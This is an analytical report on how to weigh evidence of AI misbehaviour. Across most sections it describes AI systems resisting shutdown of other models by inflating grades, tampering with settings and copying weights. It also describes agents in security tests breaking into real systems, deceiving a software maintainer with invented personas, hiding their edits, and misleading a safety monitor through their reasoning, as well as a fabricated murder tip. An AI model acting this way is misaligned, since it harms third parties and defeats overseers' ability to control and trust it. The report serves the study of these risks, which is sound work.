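| A correct answer will discourage refusals | 74% | 86% |
| None | 19% | 28% |
| A wrong answer will discourage compliance | 3% | 17% |

Only one sentence differed between the versions, so it must have caused most of the change. This comparison answers the complaint about missing controls and tests a specific hypothesis about why the models gave wrong answers. But the 90 answers for each model and condition concern only 18 transcripts, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent cases would. The researchers had also chosen refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong answers, but they might do worse on subjects chosen for them in the same way.

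Wording also mattered here. A stricter definition of what counted as following an instruction cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 86 to 7 per cent. Under that definition, the model returned no valid answer in most runs, usually because it declined to choose. A developer would probably prefer a missing grade to a false one, but a summary that reported only the fall in wrong answers would leave out the missing grades.

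The fourth case remains an anecdote. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, concluded that the company was misreporting a safety result and helped a hesitant employee raise the matter outside the company. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score this kind of coaching, so they counted only cases in which the model itself disclosed confidential information. They found none in 20 runs of Opus 4.5. Earlier versions of the scenario, with a more active employee, had produced more disclosures.

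### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California reported that models also act to prevent the shutdown of other models. The abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this behaviour in all eight models tested. Kahn (2026) describes the tests in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. One model had to grade a second model's work, or look after the server that held the second model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the first model did its job faithfully, the second would be shut down. The prompt contained no instruction to protect any model, but the files included a record of how well the two had worked together.

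The models inflated grades, interfered with shutdown settings or copied the weights elsewhere. When Gemini 3 Flash had reason to trust its partner, it interfered with the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. Although the events took place in a laboratory, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the study, *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026).

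This research avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues described. It reports rates over many runs and compares trusted partners with untrusted ones, and models with a partner with models without one. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs with a partner and 1 per cent without one. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned goal, so the models were not simply obeying an order to succeed by any means. But the record of past cooperation included a trust score, 9.5 out of 10 for the best partners, which an honest grader did not need. The score may have cued the models, as the trainers' movements cued Nim.

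The study lacked the most important control for its headline, a comparison with how models treat people. If models protect other AI models out of some kind of fellow feeling, they should protect them more than they protect people. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, ran this comparison with four models. It kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the employee to a similar extent, with no significant difference. This removes most of the reason to talk about loyalty among machines, although it does not prove that the two rates are equal. The practical problem remains, because a company that uses one model to check another's work needs honest grades whatever the reason for the leniency.

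The replication confirmed that models gave more protection to more trusted partners in most scenarios, but it did not always reproduce the original rates. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. Within one family of Qwen models, the smaller ones tended to show more of the behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a sophisticated schemer would behave this way.

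### What to ask about the next result

Readers should first ask for the rate and the range of rates it was taken from. Palisade's 97 per cent and the 99.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash are both the highest rates among many combinations of model and scenario. The highest of a hundred rates can be alarming even if most of the others are close to zero. A rate also applies only to one version of a model at one time, as the change in Gemini 3 Flash shows.

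Bad behaviour in a test may depend on the wording of the prompt, so it matters which other wordings the researchers tried. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Gemini tampered with the work in 6.2 per cent of runs, but the rate fell to 0.2 per cent when the researchers removed one sentence about wiping the model's weights. Kahn reports a similar finding from the same company in March 2026. Blackmail and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed how important the goal was, and businesses hardly ever write prompts that do. Behaviour that depends on one phrase is still a fault, since somebody will eventually use the phrase, but it is a different fault from pursuing a goal under any wording.

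A control, however large, is useful only if it changes the feature the claim is about, as DeepMind's did with the unfinished task and the replication's did with the AI partner.

Resemblance to ordinary use is the hardest of these to judge. Potter and colleagues repeated part of their study with software that companies use to run AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the other model's weights. The tools were realistic, but the company and its files were still invented. In one set of tests, DeepMind went further and gave Gemini coding tasks in its real internal research code, where a model with bad intentions would have a chance to weaken the systems that monitor it. Misbehaviour there, without any hidden goal in the prompt, would be much stronger evidence against a model than blackmail in an invented office. In DeepMind's broader simulations, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2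 to 3 per cent of scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the program running the test was set up to provoke them.

Models can also recognise an artificial test, which can make their behaviour better or worse. DeepMind found that Gemini usually behaved more safely when its reasoning identified a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it interpreted the test as measuring its ability to deceive. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent when Anthropic researchers suppressed its internal signals for being in a test. An unrealistic test can therefore hide a failure as well as produce one, so critics who dismiss alarming results because the scenario was artificial should be equally cautious about reassuring ones.

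## How is the cause decided when an AI agent acts outside its task?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies during security tests, often while writing that their targets were simulated. The testers had complete transcripts and could rerun the models from any point, but they still found the cause hard to determine. Anthropic first blamed a mistake in the set-up of its tests. Within six weeks, it concluded that this mistake had given the models the opportunity, but that the models had also reasoned badly and taken reckless risks.

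### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by having them break into practice networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of these tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

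AISI had created some of the conditions for this. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs it had also specified the task wrongly, so the agent concluded that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

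AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These numbers describe fewer separate events than they seem to. AISI says the 19 actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, and an error margin calculated as if they were would be too narrow.

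AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI concluded only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and declined to estimate how likely it was elsewhere.

The news coverage went further. Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, gave the two companies equal prominence, although one model took 17 of the 19 actions. Liu and Gold, reporting for CNN, called the incident the latest example of a model "going rogue". That phrase suggests the agent dropped its task for a purpose of its own, whereas AISI's explanation was that it deceived people to finish the task.

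### Anthropic's two accounts

Five days before AISI's report, Anthropic had disclosed three similar cases. It had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that some of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

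Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had the same name, and accessed the real company's customer data. Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for it and broke into someone else's application.

Anthropic judged in July that these cases were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had been misinformed, in their written reasoning they mostly described the targets as part of the exercise, and the newest of the three had stopped when it recognised a real company. But Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, and warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote of "real-world autonomous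 hacks", while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gave more prominence to the misunderstanding.

In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which also covered a fourth case that the first search had missed. Anthropic still named the open connection as the proximate cause and said that none of this would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. But it added a second cause, the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading the evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness means being willing to keep working on a task even when that could harm someone.

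| Model | Anthropic's reading in July | Anthropic's reading in September |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Disregarded strong evidence, and acted as it might have if it knew the internet was real |
| Research model | Stopped once it recognised a real company | Stopped, but perhaps by luck |
| Opus 4.7 | Saw that the company was real and carried on | Carried on because it assumed, without checking, that it had permission |

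Anthropic wrote that in July it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed, because it had relied on what they said they believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still used the July explanation to sum up the September assessment: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

### The evidence that changed the assessment

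A model that honestly mistook the internet for a simulation would write that it was in a simulation, and so would a model looking for an excuse to continue. Because the statement is about equally likely under both explanations, Anthropic needed other evidence to distinguish them.

Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed each piece of output the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1 per cent that way. It had attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The comparison shows that the model could recognise signs of a real system, though it exaggerates the gap because the researchers asked the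 copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original.

The researchers then tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour. They went back to the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the target was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went on acting outside the test in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the added signs. If the belief had been causing the behaviour, weakening the belief should have reduced the behaviour.

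Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when a line of output explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of runs. The evidence did change the model's behaviour, but only when it was more conclusive than evidence usually is in real situations.

In July, Anthropic cited the run in which the research model backed off as grounds for cautious optimism that newer models behave better. When researchers later reran the model from the same point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Anthropic had therefore based its optimism on one unusual run. The model might have stopped later in many of the other runs, so the figure doesn't show that it would have continued indefinitely.

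Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on what it was told about permission. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of reruns without the proof and 67 per cent with it. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read material and changed nothing. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A clearer prompt would probably have prevented this case.

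Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Such tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treated the results as inconclusive, so the evidence for bad reasoning comes mainly from the reruns.

Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well as people. When the monitor could read the reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that nobody was being harmed. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed it the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

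### AISI's follow-up

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by saying, for invalid reasons, that the people involved were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

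AISI's researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an outright statement made the model give up its route.

The results may differ because of where the statement appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, immediately before the model's next decision, while AISI put its own in a summary of past work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it came last, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Nobody has directly tested whether placement explains the difference between Anthropic's result and AISI's.

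Mythos 5 was right that the people in AISI's rebuilt test were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still count behaviour like its attacks there as important evidence, although someone could argue that the attacks were harmless and prove nothing. The original incident supports the recommendation, because the model also justified its actions there by claiming that the people were simulated, and it was wrong.

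### Rates in simulation

Anthropic built a simulation of a security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
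| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst. Anthropic emphasises that its two latest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better, but both had higher rates than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The table is better evidence of a problem with Mythos 5 than of improvement with each generation.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users give an agent an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all of them faced the same kind of tester, though Anthropic doubts that the test can rank them precisely.

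Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) applied similar methods to AISI's transcripts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The other models had to continue from steps Mythos 5 had taken, which they might never have taken themselves. The comparison therefore shows how likely each model was to attack from that point, but gives little evidence of how likely each was to reach it.

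AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other, which its staff found more usable, and now calls this a mistake. When it later retrained a half-finished copy with more of these tasks, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

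That score also came from simulated tests, so it doesn't rule out the other explanation. An agent may feel free to attack people it thinks are simulated, but hold back if it thinks someone is checking its behavior. The attack rate could therefore fall because a model has become more careful, or because it has gone from thinking the people are simulated to thinking it is being checked.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

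On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

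Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police announced the tip before the company released its own report, for the sake of "full government transparency and accountability".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covered this case among others, some of them on government websites. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that Anthropic's instructions to Haiku 4.5 prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit sending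 forms. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis might change this view.

The police agreed that the spam filter had limited the effect, but said this did not make it less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a murder. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Anthropic was mostly explaining why the model sent the tip, while the police were concerned with what a false tip can do and how long nobody noticed it. A false tip can waste a detective's time whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

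Headline writers chose between these readings. Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, led with the outcome, and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* led with a motive. In the headline of *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*, TechRadar reported that the police called the "rogue behavior" unacceptable, but the police had used "unacceptable" to describe the delay. TechRadar also wrote that Anthropic took two weeks to discover the tip, when it took ten.

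Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). This explanation fits well with a case in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form and submitted the real form when the copy failed to open. It does not fit the Philadelphia tip, the best-known case in the report, because no published account mentions an obstacle that the model was trying to get round.

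*Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations are not reliable evidence of its motives. Reruns could test whether the model meant its text as "example content". If it did, it should invent equally plausible text for a bakery's order form, and stop once told that the police form is live.

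### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | The behaviour disappears when the fault does | Sealing off the tests would have prevented the harm, but some AISI agents overstepped on solvable tasks |
| Missing instruction | A clear rule stops the agent | True of Opus 4.7; for Mythos 5 the effect faded within a few turns |
| Persistence on a hard task | Trouble follows failure, and permission to give up ends it | True of the research model; does not fit the Philadelphia tip |
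| Poor judgment in the model | Models differ in the same situation, and warning signs do not change what they do | Fits Mythos 5 best |

Two of Anthropic's cases provide unusually clear evidence for persistence. For one, researchers reran the research model with instructions that let it end the task, without penalty, if the test had broken down. In every rerun, it ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times, and meanwhile broke into an outsider's machine. A working way to end the task might have prevented both incidents without any improvement in the models' judgment.

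A missing instruction explains less than it first appears to. In another of the October cases, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. A better instruction could not have helped much, because the model had misunderstood the website.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same event. If Mythos 5 would have harmed nobody had it either lacked an internet connection or had better judgment, then the connection and the poor judgment were both necessary for the harm, and it makes little sense to divide the blame between them. Crash investigators in Tempe handled the same problem by naming a probable cause and contributing factors. The choice of a main cause depends partly on its purpose. The connection matters most for making next week's tests safe, because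 cutting it works whatever the model is like. A company deciding whether to trust the model with its files needs to know about the model's judgment, because those files may be on a connected machine. AISI (2026) treated these questions separately. It said that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and then investigated the model as well.

### Exaggeration or warning?

People who think the incidents have been exaggerated can point out that the security testers ordered the agents to break into something, set few limits and turned off the filters, a combination that members of the public do not get. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. It found no goal beyond the assigned task in those cases, and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic's *Improving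 our alignment and security efforts* adds that a review of its recent internal tests found that models had exploited faults in their containment, but found none that led to a break-in elsewhere. On this view, "rogue" is the wrong word for a tool that followed its orders too far, and the problem is one of containment, which engineers know how to fix.

The argument is strong against the headlines but weaker against the studies. In AISI's incident, the agent did try to hide what it had done, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

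Those who see a warning can add that Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe, and that outsiders did much to limit the damage. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police learned of their tip only from the company. According to Mint, an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed. The late discoveries make this suspicion reasonable.

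The two sides differ most over whether the same fault would appear outside hacking exercises. Anthropic tested this with simulated jobs in ordinary software and data engineering that a model could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60 per cent of runs. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried in 70 per cent, which suggests the fault is not unique to Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did not try in any run. The fault is therefore not confined to security work, and Anthropic seems to have reduced it, at least in situations a model could recognise as a test.

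## Which AI failures get recorded, and what do the counts show?

Anthropic's first search of its own test runs missed one of the four intrusions it eventually reported, even though it had a transcript of every run. The public has no such transcripts, and its record of AI failures consists mostly of what journalists write about and what users choose to post. People cite the growing number of entries as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, but that number depends on how often AI systems fail, how much people use them, and how many of the failures become public. The public counts rarely let anyone separate these factors.

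### How two databases collect cases

US law requires the aviation industry to report its incidents and accidents, but few makers of AI systems have a similar duty. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public catalogue of AI failures, therefore relies on cases that the press or researchers noticed. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, readers should treat the entries as representative of "public incidents" and not of every incident known in the industry. To find the first entries, a research assistant took search terms from links that two researchers had gathered, then read the results that looked relevant on the first three pages of Google.

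Volunteers now send in the cases and human editors check them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, at a time when the database had 1,460 incidents. Most of these contributors seem to have passed on an article they came across.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated and much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, each about a single event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. The monitor processes four days of news at a time, so a lawsuit or long feature that appears a month after an event may be counted as a new incident.

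Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Some of these described many events at once, and a language-model estimate of the total ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

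### Six ways to drop out of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a failure must pass to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Someone has to detect a harm before it can be recorded, and people often miss harms that are slow or thinly spread. If a bank's credit model gives lower scores to everyone from certain postcodes, each applicant sees a single refusal, and only a person who compared thousands of refusals would find the pattern. Even a break-in can go unnoticed, as it did at the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July.

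To report an AI failure, the person who notices the harm must also attribute it to AI. A refused borrower may blame the clerk who signed the letter, and a programmer whose files have vanished may assume he deleted them. Such misattribution keeps cases out of the record when the AI works behind a human employee or inside ordinary software. It rarely does so when a chatbot says something shocking to a user, because the user knows where the words came from.

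A record of the failure then has to exist and survive. Spoken conversations, deleted chats and logs that a program overwrites after a week leave little to investigate, as did the Patriot units that carried no data recorders. Regulated industries keep better records, so evidence of their failures is more likely to survive than evidence of failures in a small business or a private home.

**Disclosure.** People who hold a record of a failure may withhold it to protect a reputation, a client's secrets or national security. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the stock-market filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk more often, but very unevenly. They did so for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security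 holes, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so they can leave out a harm that falls on outsiders and costs the company nothing. All 1,901 incidents had already become public, so companies have probably reported an even smaller share of all incidents, including the secret ones.

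Once a report exists, a database also has to capture it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents that affected children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, the AIAAIC repository 141, and the AI Incident Database 47. Someone who had used only the last source would have counted far fewer incidents. The researchers excluded duplicates, so the monitor's wider news coverage probably explains much of the difference. Databases are most likely to miss reports that are in languages other than English or about people whom journalists seldom cover.

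The last filter is scope, because a database records only events that fit its definition. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but the OECD's monitor files them as hazards, so an analyst who downloads only the monitor's incidents won't see them. Definitions also explain why collectors counting similar events get such different totals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. Another group, using looser criteria and a different source, found nearly 700.

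Moderate losses at each filter compound into large ones. If a fatal crash of a driverless car has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53 per cent of such crashes reach the database. If a biased credit decision has a 50 per cent chance at each filter, fewer than 2 per cent of such decisions do. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how the crash could be over 30 times as likely to be recorded as the credit decision.

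### The counting formula

The three influences on a count combine by multiplication:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × share recorded

The true incident rate is the number of incidents per use, reported or not. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, 1 in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and 2 per cent of those failures reach a database. The database then gains 20 entries. If it gains 40 the next year, the number of conversations may have doubled, or thebot's failure rate, or the share of failures that journalists report. Nobody outside the AI companies has a list of the conversations that went well, the equivalent of the shuttle flights without O-ring damage in the Challenger case.

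One response is to divide incidents by an estimate of use, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) does for 2023 to 2025. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) The paper's measure of incidents combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and removed content. Its measure of use combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Incidents rose to 3.8 times their 2023 level and use rose to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

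Dividing recorded failures by exposure gives the true failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that get recorded. The fall in this ratio could therefore mean that AI became five times as reliable, or that a failure became one-fifth as likely to be recorded. Trout and colleagues lean towards better reliability, but they suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of failures as these become routine and journalists lose interest. They reran the analysis 45 times, leaving out a different source or pair of sources each time, and the ratio clearly fell in 44 of the runs. This is good evidence that no single source produced the result, but the check would not reveal a bias shared by most of the sources.

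The trend also depends on what is counted and what the count is divided by. When Trout and colleagues divided database entries by business spending alone, the ratio fell by 91 per cent in two years. When they divided OpenAI's removals and reports of harmful content by the number of messages its users sent, the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent in the one year for which they had data. Critics who look only at a rising count, as *The Watchtower Imperative* did, can conclude that safety work is falling behind, while an insurer who divides by spending can conclude the opposite.

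Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate exposure and harm separately for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm therefore increased by a factor of about 1.7 while the failure rate fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Someone who had only the harm figures would have concluded that chatbots were handling these conversations worse.

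The estimate depends heavily on data from one company, OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to every chatbot in both years. They also inferred from OpenAI's test results that its default model gave undesired answers about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025 and about 8 per cent from that October. They multiplied exposure by these percentages to estimate harm, so the fall in the failure rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests of difficult conversations. Their model of the uncertainty gave a weight of only 59 per cent to the conclusion that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell.

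### Nearly 700 cases from posts on X

News-based databases rarely record cases like an AI agent quietly editing the wrong file. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for such cases in screenshots and shared conversations that users had posted on X, and found 698 between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The count rose 4.9-fold over those five months, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 cases.

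The study counts 698 "scheming-related" incidents, a wider category than the scheming its title suggests. An incident counts if an agent openly ignores an instruction, or if it hides something without having a conflicting goal, so an entry does not need both concealment and a conflicting goal. In one case, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. In another, an agent that could not delete some files in the permitted way found a way that nobody had blocked.

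Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a keyword search to find about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post, including its images, from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless another explanation was more plausible. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more.

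Many of these posts described the same events. For example, 112 were about an agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its owner told it to stop. The researchers used software to group posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and kind of action within 60 days. They reviewed every group of three or more posts separately.

This review missed some errors. It counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, but by the study's own description, one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another follows up a case already on the list, and a third is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The deletion also seems to be one that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. Errors like these probably change the total by a few per cent at most.

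Errors in the scoring could matter more. To check the scores, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' joint rating slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers had chosen those posts to include plenty of real examples, while only about 1 post in 200 qualified in the full collection. A check on 52 posts cannot detect an error that affects 1 irrelevant post in 500, yet if the model wrongly passed posts at that rate, it would produce about 370 false cases, or some 40 per cent of the 895.

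False cases of this kind would not explain the rise, however. If the model made such errors at a constant rate, they would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts it read, and the true cases would have grown more than 4.9-fold. The direction of the trend is therefore more trustworthy than the total of 698.

### What the fivefold rise could mean

To check whether people had simply begun to post more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the incidents with two other counts from X over the same period. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. Incidents per screened post still almost tripled. A statistical model that adjusted for both counts also found that incidents rose by roughly 27 per cent a month, compared with 47 per cent without the adjustment. The result is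 extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

These comparisons adjust for increased talk about AI misbehaviour, but not for increased use of AI agents. Several new models and agent programs came out during the study, including OpenClaw, the program behind the deleted emails, which appeared in November 2025. The comparisons also don't rule out that people who saw misbehaviour had become more likely to post good evidence of it. Small differences in evidence could affect the count, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. A cropped screenshot might score 4 and a complete one 5, so the count could grow because users had learned to post the whole exchange.

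Each row of the following table would produce the observed rise.

| Growth in use of agents | Change in misbehaviour per use | Change in share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times | None |
| 4.9 times | None | None |
| 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.9 times | None | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | Halved | About doubled |

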